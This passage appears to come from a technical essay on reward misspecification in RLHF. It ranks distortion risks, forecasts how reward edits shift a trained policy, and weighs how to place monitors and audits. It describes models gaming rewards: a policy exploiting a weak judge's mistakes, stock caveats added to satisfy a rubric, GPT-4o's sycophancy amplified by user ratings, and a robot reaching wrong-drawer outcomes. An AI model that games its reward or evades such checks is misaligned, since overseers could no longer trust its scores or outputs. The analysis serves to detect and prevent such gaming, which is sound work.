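Correcting completeness and honesty together regains 0.0421 of the 0.0463 shortfall. This is less than the sum of their separate gains because reducing the excess effort on completeness already frees some for honesty. The developer should therefore recalculate the ranking after each correction.

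The reward weights also have to be on the normalised scale. If they were ten times larger, correcting accuracy's weight from 3 to 0.4 would lower the value from 0.411 to 0.293, because it would take weight from a dimension that was already getting too little effort. Moving each reward weight to its own best value, instead of to w, avoids this problem. In the original example, this raises accuracy's gain to 0.0094 and puts honesty slightly ahead of completeness (0.0271 against 0.0266).

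### Why λ is hard to estimate

The ranking by gain depends on λ, unlike the ranking by D. Completeness ranks first at λ = 0.2 and honesty at λ = 0.8. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation, but it isn't clear what the condition without evaluation should be for a trained model.

A trained policy keeps the habits it learned from the reward even when nothing is scoring its answers, so switching off the evaluator after training shows no difference, however large λ is. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, that shows how it responds to tests, not how strongly the training reward shaped its ordinary answers.

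The model before training is an imperfect baseline for the policy, because it doesn't divide its effort according to the principal's weights either. If it already wrote too much and hedged too little, the comparison would mix those tendencies with the effect of the reward.

Another approach is to work backwards from how the trained policy divides its effort. For a measured dimension i and an unmeasured dimension j, the model implies

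λ/(1−λ) = (wⱼ · (eᵢ/eⱼ)^(1/σ) − wᵢ) / rᵢ

In the example, accuracy gets 5.44 times as much effort as honesty, and the square root of 5.44 is 2.33. This gives (0.3 × 2.33 − 0.4)/0.3 = 1, so λ is 0.5. But the calculation depends on the production function, which nobody knows precisely. The same division of effort would imply a λ of 0.59 if the exponent a were 0.4, and 0.39 if it were 0.6.

Each measured dimension gives its own estimate of λ, so we can use the formula to check whether the policy follows a mixture of r and w. In the example, accuracy, completeness and readability all give 0.5. If real data gave 0.2 from one dimension and 0.8 from another, and measurement error couldn't explain the gap, the policy would not be following such a mixture. The revealed-preference test that Wang and Huang suggest cannot detect such a failure.

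The value of λ probably also depends on when training stops. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a reward model during training and measured how the policy responded under different KL penalties. The strength of the penalty didn't affect the initial response. Later the response levelled off at about half of what the standard theory predicts, as if there were a further, hidden penalty. So even a developer who knows the reward and the KL penalty can't calculate how far the reward will move the policy.

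The practical alternative is to fit λ to earlier training runs with similar rewards and settings or, if there are none, to try a wide range of values and see whether the priorities change.

### Carrying estimation error into the ranking

The estimates of w and r have errors too. If the errors are independent and each estimate has a standard error of 20%, the logarithm of r/w has a standard error of about 0.28, which gives the following 95% ranges.

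| Dimension | r/w | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.5 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Readability | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.3 |

There is about a 29% chance that readability really has a higher ratio than completeness, but less than a 1% chance that accuracy has a higher ratio than readability. The developer can rely on accuracy ranking below the other two, but not on the order of completeness and readability.

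Percentage errors make no sense for a reward weight near zero, and a perturbation experiment often gives only a range for such a weight. If honesty's reward weight lies between −0.05 and 0.05, its D at λ = 0.5 lies between 0.42 and 0.58. Honesty still has the lowest D of the four dimensions, so more answer pairs would add little.

The gains depend on all the weights at once, so simulation is the easiest way to find their uncertainty:

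1. Draw a random sample, with replacement, of the people whose answers produced the principal weights, and estimate the weights again.
2. Do the same with the answer pairs that produced the reward weights, and rescale the result.
3. Draw a value of λ from its plausible range.
4. Calculate the gain from correcting each dimension, and rank the gains.
5. Repeat a thousand times or more, and count how often each dimension takes each rank.

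Each draw samples whole people and whole pairs because one person's weights are related, and one edited answer can affect several estimates. The output is a statement such as "honesty is among the top two in 95% of the draws", which is more useful than a single ranked list. But the simulation covers only random error, so if all the raters miss invented dosages, every draw will contain the same error.

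### A different index under the same name

Nadaf's library for examining reward models also includes a "distortion index" based on Wang and Huang's paper, but it measures something else. The user supplies probes, which are pairs of answers labelled with the dimensions they test. The index rescales each probe's score difference Δ to a number between 0 and 1:

c = (Δ − smallest Δ) / (largest Δ − smallest Δ)

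The coverage of a dimension is C = 1 − Π(1 − c), where c is the coverage from a single probe and the product runs over all the dimension's probes. The dimension's distortion is then 1 − C/(highest C of any dimension). A high distortion means that the evaluation covers the dimension poorly, which is the reverse of Wang and Huang's index, where poor coverage gives a low value. A dimension with no probes gets the maximum distortion of 1.

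Suppose accuracy, completeness and readability have one probe each, with score differences of 5, 3 and 1. The c values are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the distortions are 0, 0.5 and 1. Readability gets the same distortion as a dimension with no probes, although the reward does respond to readability. Adding a second completeness probe, also with a difference of 3, lowers the distortion for completeness from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the reward model has not changed.

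This index can flag a dimension that nobody has tested, but it contains no principal weights, so it cannot detect when a reward overweights a dimension. For example, a reward model that greatly overvalued completeness would get a completeness distortion close to zero.

### Forecasts tested on trained policies

No published experiment seems to have ranked dimensions by Wang and Huang's D and then trained a policy to check the ranking. In April 2026, Nadaf had proposed a similar test of the coverage index but not yet run it. The test would leave one dimension out of the evaluation, train a policy against the resulting reward model, and check whether that dimension gets worse.

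The experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues comes closest, because it tests whether reward weights predict what a policy learns. They measured a feature's reward weight in a perturbation experiment, as the average fall in a reward model's score when they deleted the feature and left every other character in place. They then retrained copies of the reward model to raise or lower the weights of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources.

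Six starting policies of 1.7 billion parameters were each trained separately with eight altered reward models and one control, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. Two forecasts of how each feature would change were fixed before the first run. The first combines the changes in how much reward each feature earns with how the features vary together in the policy's current answers. The second, the covariance forecast, doesn't use those per-feature changes. It scores many answers to each prompt with the old and new reward models and calculates whether answers with more of the feature gain more reward from the change.

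| Forecast | Directions correct, steps 20–30 | Change explained, steps 20–30 | Directions correct, steps 160–200 | Change explained, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 17 of 20 | 58% | 20 of 20 | 50% |
| Covariance | 18 of 20 | 81% | 20 of 20 | 82% |

The reward change from deleting each feature therefore predicted direction well but size much less well. Most of the gap came from length, which has no such measurement because nobody can delete length without also deleting content. Including the reward change from deleting ordinary content raised the forecast's late figure to 73%.

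The effect of one feature on the score also depended on which others were present. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49. A developer who tests one kind of formatting at a time would greatly underestimate how much formatting raises the score overall.

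These results support using reward weights to predict the direction of change, but they don't validate D. The features are mostly formatting, and the forecasts involve no principal weights. The table also leaves out two of the eight altered reward models, under which 48% and 30% of answers reached the length limit. A rule fixed in advance required this exclusion, but the exclusion removes the runs in which length grew out of control.

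Wang, Zhang and colleagues also forecast harm, which they measured as the gap between the training reward and the scores of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the altered reward models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order had reversed. Three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order, so reversal doesn't always happen, but a ranking made before training can quickly go out of date.

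### How common a behaviour is and what it replaces

The covariance forecast includes something that D lacks: how often the policy already shows a behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive its role for a behaviour that is either present or absent. If a share p of the starting model's answers to a prompt show the behaviour, and those answers score G points more than the others on average, light training under a KL penalty of weight β changes the share by about

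p(1 − p) · G/β

With the same reward gap, a behaviour found in 30% of answers initially grows about 21 times as fast as one found in 1%. Training can hardly amplify a behaviour that the model almost never shows. Under heavier training, the average gap is no longer enough to predict whether a behaviour will spread, because a few very high-scoring answers can make it spread even if it scores below average overall.

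*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea, borrowed from population genetics, to 318 training runs. Its equation combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with the behaviour's advantage under the reward, and uses one learning constant fitted to a single run. With measurements taken only before training, the equation predicted whether different reward functions would increase or reduce a misbehaviour.

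It also matters what a behaviour replaces. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using a reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points, with no clear increase in wrong-drawer openings.

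The reward model scored wrong-drawer attempts no higher than successes but well above the starting policy's usual failures, in which the robot made little progress. Training therefore replaced those failures with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. Luo and colleagues conclude that an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace.

They tested this rule on a second task, stacking a red cube with a decoy beside it. They used only the starting policy's attempts to predict which of three cube arrangements would lead to more stacking of the decoy. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. This is stronger evidence than D has, although robot tasks with a few distinct outcomes are simpler than written answers with many overlapping qualities.

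For written answers, the same check would compare bluffing answers with the answers they are likely to replace. If the starting model mostly gives vague replies that score poorly, training can make confident bluffs more common even when honest answers would score higher. The check uses only sampled answers, their scores and labels showing which ones bluff, so it needs far fewer resources than a training run.

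### Previewing a trained policy

Developers can also try to preview the whole policy instead of forecasting one dimension at a time. Hamidieh and colleagues do this by combining models already trained from the same starting point on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, and every model has reached the theoretical optimum for its reward, the new optimum has a simple form:

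log π_new = log π_start + Σ αₖ (log πₖ − log π_start) + a constant

Here π is the probability that a model gives to an answer, πₖ is that probability under the model trained on reward k, and αₖ is that reward's weight in the sum. In practice, PoEM applies the formula one token at a time. Suppose the starting model gives a word a probability of 10%, the model trained on a reward with weight 0.7 gives it 20%, and the model trained on a reward with weight 0.3 gives it 5%. PoEM gives the word 10% × 2^0.7 × 0.5^0.3, or 13.2%, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

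When the weights are unknown, PoEM estimates them by scoring a small set of answers with the new reward and regressing those scores on the differences in log probability between the trained models and the starting model. A coverage score measures how well the regression predicts the new reward's scores on held-out answers.

The previews were accurate for rewards that were weighted sums. For three mixtures of correctness and length on mathematics problems, PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average answer length. The best single existing model was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. A developer choosing between rubric weights could use PoEM to preview the trade-off each choice would produce, without estimating λ or a production function.

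Entirely new rewards were harder to preview. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a preview as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain from real training and came no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Three of 23 previews with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage.

PoEM needs a collection of models trained on suitable rewards, and most of these experiments used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. PoEM would be most useful for ranking distortion risks if it could predict what happens to dimensions the reward ignores, such as honesty in the ibuprofen answer, but Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether it can. They also warn that the coverage score can miss a rare exploit of the reward. If no answer in the scored sample contains the exploit, coverage stays high, even though real training may find it and make it common.

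## Where to place monitoring

Wang and Huang list two alternatives for a high-risk dimension, monitoring it or adjusting its reward. However, these affect the policy differently, and a measurement used for one is less useful for the other.

### Three uses of a measurement

Suppose a developer finds a way to measure honesty about uncertainty in answers like the one about ibuprofen. The developer can add the measurement to the reward, so that honest answers score higher. Or they can keep it out of the reward and use it as a held-out monitor, scoring saved versions of the policy (checkpoints) to help decide when to stop training or whether to release the model. They can also use it in an audit, where people closely examine a sample of answers and may find faults nobody had thought to list.

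Adding the measurement to the reward is the only option that directly changes the policy's incentives, but the measurement then loses its independence. Once training optimises a measurement, its score can keep rising after the quality it was meant to track has peaked, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with the reward from their weak judge.

For example, if the developer adds a line about uncertainty to the rubric, the policy might learn to end every answer with a stock caveat, much as the medical model learned to add disclaimers. The developer then needs another measure of honesty that a stock caveat can't satisfy. They could ask each question twice, once naming the person's tablets and once leaving them out. An honest model admits that it doesn't know the tablets only in the second case, while a stock caveat appears in both.

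Held-out monitors also lose independence, but more slowly. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the monitor's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The checkpoint with the highest score will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Scoring it again on new prompts removes this overestimate. But a developer who keeps changing the reward until the monitor's score improves is in effect training on the monitor, so it helps to reserve a separate measurement for the release decision.

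The value of an audit depends on which answers it samples. If people check 300 random answers and find no invented dosages, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of answers contain one. But if a tenth of prompts involve dangerous decisions, only about 30 of the 300 answers come from those prompts, so the audit shows only that the rate for them is below about 10%. Taking all 300 answers from those prompts, and again finding no invented dosages, would lower that limit to about 1%.

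### Loss avoided per unit of cost

A sensible rule is to start with the dimension where a correction or check avoids the most loss per unit of effort. In the four-dimension example at λ = 0.5, correcting completeness and correcting honesty gain about the same, but the effort required may be very different. The rubric already measures completeness, so the developer only has to change a weight and check the result. Honesty needs a new criterion, which experts have to write and test. The table uses assumed values for this effort, in days of work.

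| Dimension | Days | Gain alone | Gain per day | Gain once completeness is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2 | 0.0255 | 0.0127 | – |
| Honesty | 10 | 0.0255 | 0.0025 | 0.0166 |
| Readability | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0053 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 0.0054 | 0.0013 | −0.0016 |

Completeness is the first dimension to monitor. Correcting its reward makes correcting honesty less valuable, as the previous section showed, but triples the value of correcting readability, because readability would otherwise get too much of the effort moved away from completeness.

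Correcting accuracy now does harm. It raises accuracy's reward weight to the right level, but some of the extra effort spent on accuracy is taken from honesty, which still has no weight in the reward. Once honesty is also corrected, correcting accuracy helps again, by 0.0021.

Choosing the correction with the best gain per day at each step can also use limited time poorly. With 12 days, the developer would correct completeness and then readability, regaining 0.031 but leaving too little time for honesty. Correcting completeness and honesty uses all 12 days and regains 0.042. Four dimensions give only 16 possible combinations, so the developer can compare them all.

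These gains are for corrections to the reward. A monitor avoids a loss only if it finds a problem and somebody acts on the result, so its value is roughly

p · d · L − (1 − p) · f · C

where p is the chance of a problem, d is the chance that the monitor detects it, L is the loss that acting on it avoids, f is the chance of a false alarm when there is no problem, and C is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that training will lead the model to invent dosages, and releasing such a model would cost 100 units. A monitor that detects the problem 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, at a cost of 10 units, is worth 23.3 units before its own running costs.

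The formula assumes that the developer would release the model if there were no monitor. If a problem is nearly certain, the developer should correct the reward without waiting for a monitor. The ibuprofen rubric has no criterion for honesty, so it is clear without measurement that the reward neglects it. Accuracy is a better candidate for monitoring because the estimates don't show whether the reward encourages too little accuracy or too much.

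### Coverage and internalisation

Developers can also reduce the loss by making the policy depend less on the reward in the first place. Wang and Huang call this improving preference internalisation, which means lowering λ. Their Corollary 2 claims that internalisation and evaluation coverage are complements, so that improving one makes improving the other more valuable. They write this as

∂²L/∂κ∂λ > 0

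where L is now the principal's loss relative to the first-best allocation and κ is the share of dimensions that the evaluation leaves unmeasured. They explain the idea but do not prove the inequality.

The inequality implies that better coverage and better internalisation are substitutes. The benefit of better coverage is ∂L/∂κ, the rate at which the loss falls as κ falls. If the mixed second derivative is positive, this benefit grows with λ, so better coverage helps most when internalisation is poor. At λ = 0, the policy ignores the reward and follows the principal's objective, so the loss is already zero and better coverage cannot reduce it.

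The earlier example with two dimensions, completeness and honesty, each worth 1 per unit to the principal, shows this in numbers.

| λ | Value with honesty unmeasured | Gain from rewarding honesty at weight 1 | Gain from rewarding honesty at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13.4 | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | +4.1 | +1.8 |

With the correct weight, the gain from coverage rises with λ. The gain from internalisation likewise depends on coverage. Lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 gains 2.5 when honesty is unmeasured and nothing when the reward already weights honesty correctly.

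The last column shows that the inequality doesn't always hold. If honesty has five times its proper weight in the reward, measuring it makes the outcome worse at λ = 0.5 but better at λ = 0.9. Whether more coverage helps therefore depends on the weight given to the added dimension.

Half of Wang and Huang's explanation implies that internalisation and coverage are substitutes. They point out that internalisation matters most when many dimensions are unmeasured, because the policy then has no other reason to put effort into them. They also claim that coverage is especially valuable at low λ, but this cannot be right near λ = 0. This objection doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption that the policy's own inclinations match the principal's. If they don't match, there is a loss at λ = 0, but extra coverage can't reduce it because the policy isn't responding to the reward.

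Wang and Huang's practical advice to plan the two kinds of improvement together still holds after the correction, because the best amount to spend on one still depends on the other. But a developer with a well-internalised model should expect less benefit from a longer rubric, not more. Since estimates of λ are poor, as the previous section explained, a held-out monitor is useful for checking whether the model is well internalised.

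### Monitoring what the agent tends to neglect

Economists have studied how employers should divide a limited budget for checking work. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) models an employer who already has raw performance data and decides how to turn them into ratings that determine pay. More informative ratings cost more to produce.

With two tasks, the evidence about effort on task i is

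Zᵢ = 1 − (probability of the data if the worker neglects task i) / (probability if the worker makes an effort)

Data that would be much more likely under neglect make Zᵢ very negative. Li and Yang prove that the cheapest contract that gets effort on both tasks ranks performance by

(m₁ + m₁₂)Z₁ + (m₂ + m₁₂)Z₂ − m₁₂Z₁Z₂

Here m₁, m₂ and m₁₂ measure how hard it is to deter the worker from neglecting task 1, task 2 or both. The ratio (m₁ + m₁₂)/(m₂ + m₁₂) shows how to divide attention between the tasks, so the employer should concentrate on the task the worker is more tempted to neglect.

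Li and Yang's example is a cashier who scans items and is supposed to be warm to customers. In a simulation with only two ratings, they made the scanner data more precise. This made careless scanning harder to get away with, but it also made being cold to customers relatively more tempting. The best response was to put more resources into analysing customer feedback and fewer into the scanner data. The result depends on the chosen parameters, which they assume are reasonable.

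Similarly, a developer who has a good automatic fact-checker for the ibuprofen answers may do better to spend the next part of the budget on measuring honesty than on more precise fact-checking. But Li and Yang's ratings determine pay, so their result applies to measurements in the reward and not to a held-out monitor, which doesn't deter anything.

### Concentrated, random and undisclosed checks

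If checks are expensive, a developer can run them on only some answers. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares high-stakes tests to police looking for speeding drivers. Announcing a test's exact requirements is like telling drivers where the police are. He shows that this works better for students who find learning hard, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students.

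Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine is $100. If nobody knows which miles they are watching, speeding on any given mile carries an expected fine of $10. A driver who gains $5 per mile from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, but a driver who gains $20 will ignore it everywhere. If the police announce where they are, the second driver at least slows down on those 10 miles.

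The same arithmetic applies to a reward. Suppose inventing a dosage earns the policy 0.05 for completeness, and a fact-check that catches the invention deducts 0.3. Checking a random tenth of all prompts gives an expected deduction of 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 gain and so too small to stop the inventions. Checking every answer to the most dangerous tenth of prompts gives a deduction of 0.3 on those prompts. The policy reads the prompt before it answers, so it can learn not to invent dosages there, but the remaining prompts go unchecked. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) finds that concentrating enforcement in random bursts can likewise be part of the best policing strategy.

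A developer could also keep the random checks and double the deduction to 0.6, which raises the expected deduction to 0.06, so that inventions lower the expected reward everywhere. This makes the reward noisier. It may also have less effect than calculated, because algorithms such as GRPO rescale rewards. A developer who uses such an algorithm should check all the sampled answers to a prompt or none of them, because the algorithm compares those answers with one another.

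The case for hiding how a measure works is more limited. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier, while the employer doesn't. No contract that pays known rates for the two tasks, and no choice between such contracts, gets both types of worker to put effort into both tasks. Instead, the employer can announce two possible pay schedules and choose between them at random after the work is done.

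Suppose one schedule pays $3 per unit on the first task and $1 on the second, and the other reverses the rates. A worker who puts 10 units of effort into one task earns either $30 or $10, depending on the schedule. Dividing the effort equally earns $20 under both. A risk-averse worker therefore has a reason to divide effort more evenly.

Ederer and colleagues prove that a known schedule is better in three cases: when the worker has no private information about the tasks, when the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to produce effort on both tasks, and when the employer doesn't gain enough from balanced effort to offset the extra risk. Most reward training falls under the second case. Standard algorithms increase the average reward, so an even chance of 30 or 10 is worth the same as a certain 20. Training also samples so many answers that the policy can learn the average weights however well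 the developer hides them. The theory of undisclosed weights therefore doesn't explain why dropping rubric criteria at random helped.

Secrecy may be more useful against the people who train the model. Ederer and colleagues recount that *U.S. News* published the exact weights behind its law school rankings, and some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and creating make-work jobs for their own graduates. A training team that knows every item in the release test can similarly tune the model to it, even with good intentions. A separate team could keep the items private and report only the results.

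Another option is to reveal only part of a measurement. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) studies ratings of agents who can spend effort on window dressing, which improves the measured indicator but adds no value. Under a condition on how informative the indicator is about each kind of effort, the best rating gives the same rating to all results at the end of the scale where the indicator reflects window dressing more than real work. For instance, if answers with more than five references are mostly padded, a reward could treat five references and fifteen alike, so that the policy gains nothing from adding more.

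### Monitoring with an open reward model

A developer who has the reward model's parameters can track how sensitive it is to each dimension as the policy's answers change during training:

1. Before training, prepare counterfactual pairs for each dimension and measure the reward weights with them.
2. At regular intervals, sample new answers to the same few hundred prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts and evaluated every 25 training steps.
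3. Edit the new answers to make new pairs, and measure the reward weights again.
4. Measure how much each dimension has changed in the answers since the previous check.
5. Multiply each change by the average of the old and new reward weights, and compare the total with the rise in reward.
6. Measure the dimensions that the reward leaves out with held-out monitors.

The fifth step shows where the extra reward came from. In the earlier example of an open reward model, removing one incorrect claim added 1.8 points and making the text four grades easier added 2.7. Suppose the reward rises by 3.0 points while answers become three grades easier and contain 0.2 fewer incorrect claims on average. If the weights have stayed the same, readability accounts for 2.0 points and accuracy for 0.4. The remaining 0.6 comes from something not on the list. If this remainder keeps growing, the developer should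 read the highest-scoring answers to find out what is raising the reward.

The calculation is approximate because dimensions interact and overlap, so the same improvement can count twice. It also covers only what the reward model rewards. If the policy starts to bluff without affecting the score, the calculation won't detect it, which is why the sixth step is necessary.

Nadaf's library can automate some of this work. It flags concepts that align well with the reward head and are known to be easy to exploit, and it recommends that users supply their own concepts. Another tool compares the directions of different reward terms, which could help a developer decide whether to add a new one. It labels two terms as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if below −0.3.

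An "aligned" label describes the reward model and doesn't show that a policy will improve both qualities together. Nadaf found cosines above 0.5 between all of Skywork's main quality dimensions, so the tool would label every pair as aligned, including correctness and verbosity. Yet Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model became much more verbose and less accurate during training.

### Monitoring with a black-box evaluator

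A developer without access to the evaluator's parameters has to rely on its scores and on other judges. Repeating the edit tests on current answers shows whether the evaluator now rewards something it didn't at the beginning. Judges from other model families can then score the same answers, first with the training rubric and then without one. Together, these results help locate the fault.

| Training judge | Other judges, same rubric | Other judges, no rubric | Likely cause |
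|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Score stalls or falls | Prefer the old model | The training judge makes mistakes that the policy exploits |
| Score rises | Score rises | Prefer the old model | The rubric omits or underweights something |
| Score rises | Score rises | Prefer the new model | These checks find no problem |

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge fits the first row, and their run with the better judge fits the second. Both faults can occur at once, so replacing a weak judge may reveal a rubric problem that the judge's mistakes had hidden. In science, the better judge nearly removed the loss in overall quality, but judges without a rubric still preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time.

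Testing the training judge before spending money on training is also worthwhile. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate judges with their reference panel on answers from the untrained model. In medicine, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its verdicts, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5. These rates are only a starting point because they can rise during training.

Using several judges doesn't guarantee independent errors. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the panel rejected. Half-met criteria, unstated content and loose matches each accounted for roughly a third. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the better one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as evidence of a basic limit of rubric grading, but OpenAI developed both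 judges, so it could also come from related training.

The reference panel has a similar weakness, because one of its three members, GPT-5.4, is also an OpenAI model. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar benchmarks, with F1 scores (which penalize both missed and false credit) of roughly 79 to 81 out of 100. This is good enough for a monitor, but people should still check a sample of answers, especially where the judges disagree.

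### Two signals for when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues propose two ways to detect that training has stopped helping. One is the exploitation rate, which is calculated over the criteria that the training judge credits at the current checkpoint but didn't credit 25 steps earlier. It is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a total weight of 9, the rate is 45%.

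| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (better) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly rewarded improvement was false according to the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem. On HealthBench, which wasn't part of the reward, the weak-judge policy's score peaked at step 200 and fell by a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the better judge kept improving through the last checkpoint.

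The panel counts a credit as false only if all three judges reject it, so the measured rate is probably too low. The rate can also rise without the policy finding new exploits. Once real improvement has stopped, few new credits reflect progress. Many come from random changes in the answers or the judge's verdicts, and borderline mistakes are likely to make up a large share of the new credits. The cause of the rise may not matter for deciding when to stop training, since further training is unhelpful in either case.

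Calculating the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade the answers at every checkpoint. The second signal, the self-internalisation gap, needs only the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's system prompt (its standing instructions) and sample 10 answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

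Δ = average log probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

If the typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, Δ is −0.105. A value closer to zero means that the policy's output without the rubric is more like the output of a policy given the rubric.

In each of the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's rubric score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is limited evidence that Δ tracks the panel's score, because any two measurements that rise quickly and then level off will be highly correlated. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, since Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four runs, although that margin is fairly wide given that the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. With the weak judges, the training reward was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score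 had peaked.

A more serious limitation for a developer worried about unmeasured dimensions is that the gap, Δ, tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the better judge, Δ kept improving to the last checkpoint, although the final model was less concise, relevant and accurate than the untrained one. A developer who watched only Δ would have seen no reason to stop. Developers can therefore use Δ as an easy check for a failing judge, but they need judges who don't use the rubric to detect when the rubric itself is failing.

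### A release without a sycophancy check

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too eager to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April, finished the next day and started a full rollback on 28 April.

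The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal deducts 1 point for a flattering answer and user feedback adds 3. If feedback has 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2. At 30%, it raises the reward by 0.2, so training now encourages flattery.

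Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

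The A/B test was a weak check because it was not independent of the reward. OpenAI's usual A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that it had just added to training. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in a test that measures approval. The expert testers provided more independent evidence, but the company had no rule for weighing their doubts against good A/B results.

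OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm and then restored the previous version of the model. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the incident, the company said it would also refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. The longer account from 2 May describes changes to the release process:

- OpenAI was adding sycophancy evaluations to the checks it runs before a release.
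- It committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Previously, it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress.
- It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let users volunteer for an early test phase.

The first two changes address the gaps that let the update through: sycophancy wasn't measured, and the people who noticed the problem lacked authority. Both changes were still commitments when OpenAI published them, and neither post reports how they worked in a later release. The new evaluations also need a threshold set in advance, such as no more sycophancy than in the previous version. Without one, positive user feedback could outweigh a poor sycophancy score, just as it outweighed the testers'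 doubts.

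## Agents with many tools, and agents that can weaken the evaluation

A model that acts through tools can fail in more ways than one that only writes answers. Suppose the assistant that answers the ibuprofen question can also read the patient's medication list, search a drug database and message a pharmacist. It has to use each tool correctly and also combine them correctly. It could misread the list and search for the wrong tablet, or message the pharmacist before reading the list.

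### How the number of dimensions grows

Wang and Huang turn this observation into a fifth axiom. They count at least one quality dimension for each tool and at least one more for each pair of tools that interact. If an agent has T tools and a share α of the pairs interact, the number of dimensions is

N ≥ T + α · T(T−1)/2

Their Proposition 2 assumes that each dimension takes at least some fixed amount of effort to check. If the budget for checks grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero as T grows. They expect this to be the usual case, because connecting a new tool takes about the same work however many tools the agent already has, but checking how it combines with the others takes more work as their number grows.

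If a fifth of the pairs interact (α = 0.2) and the developer can run at most three checks per tool, that is enough for up to 21 tools. The last two columns give the loss relative to the first best in the effort model, with λ = 0.5, square-root production and every dimension worth the same to the principal.

| Tools | Dimensions | Affordable checks | Coverage | Loss if each check keeps its weight | Loss if the total reward weight stays fixed |
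|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 | 60 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 295 | 150 | 51% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 300 | 28% | 6% | 22% |
| 500 | 25,450 | 1,500 | 6% | 2% | 55% |

Wang and Huang also claim that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of incompleteness. They derive this from Proposition 1, which proves that partial coverage causes a loss but doesn't prove that the loss grows as coverage falls. In fact, with no coverage, every effective weight is (1−λ)w, so the weights are in the right proportions and there is no distortion.

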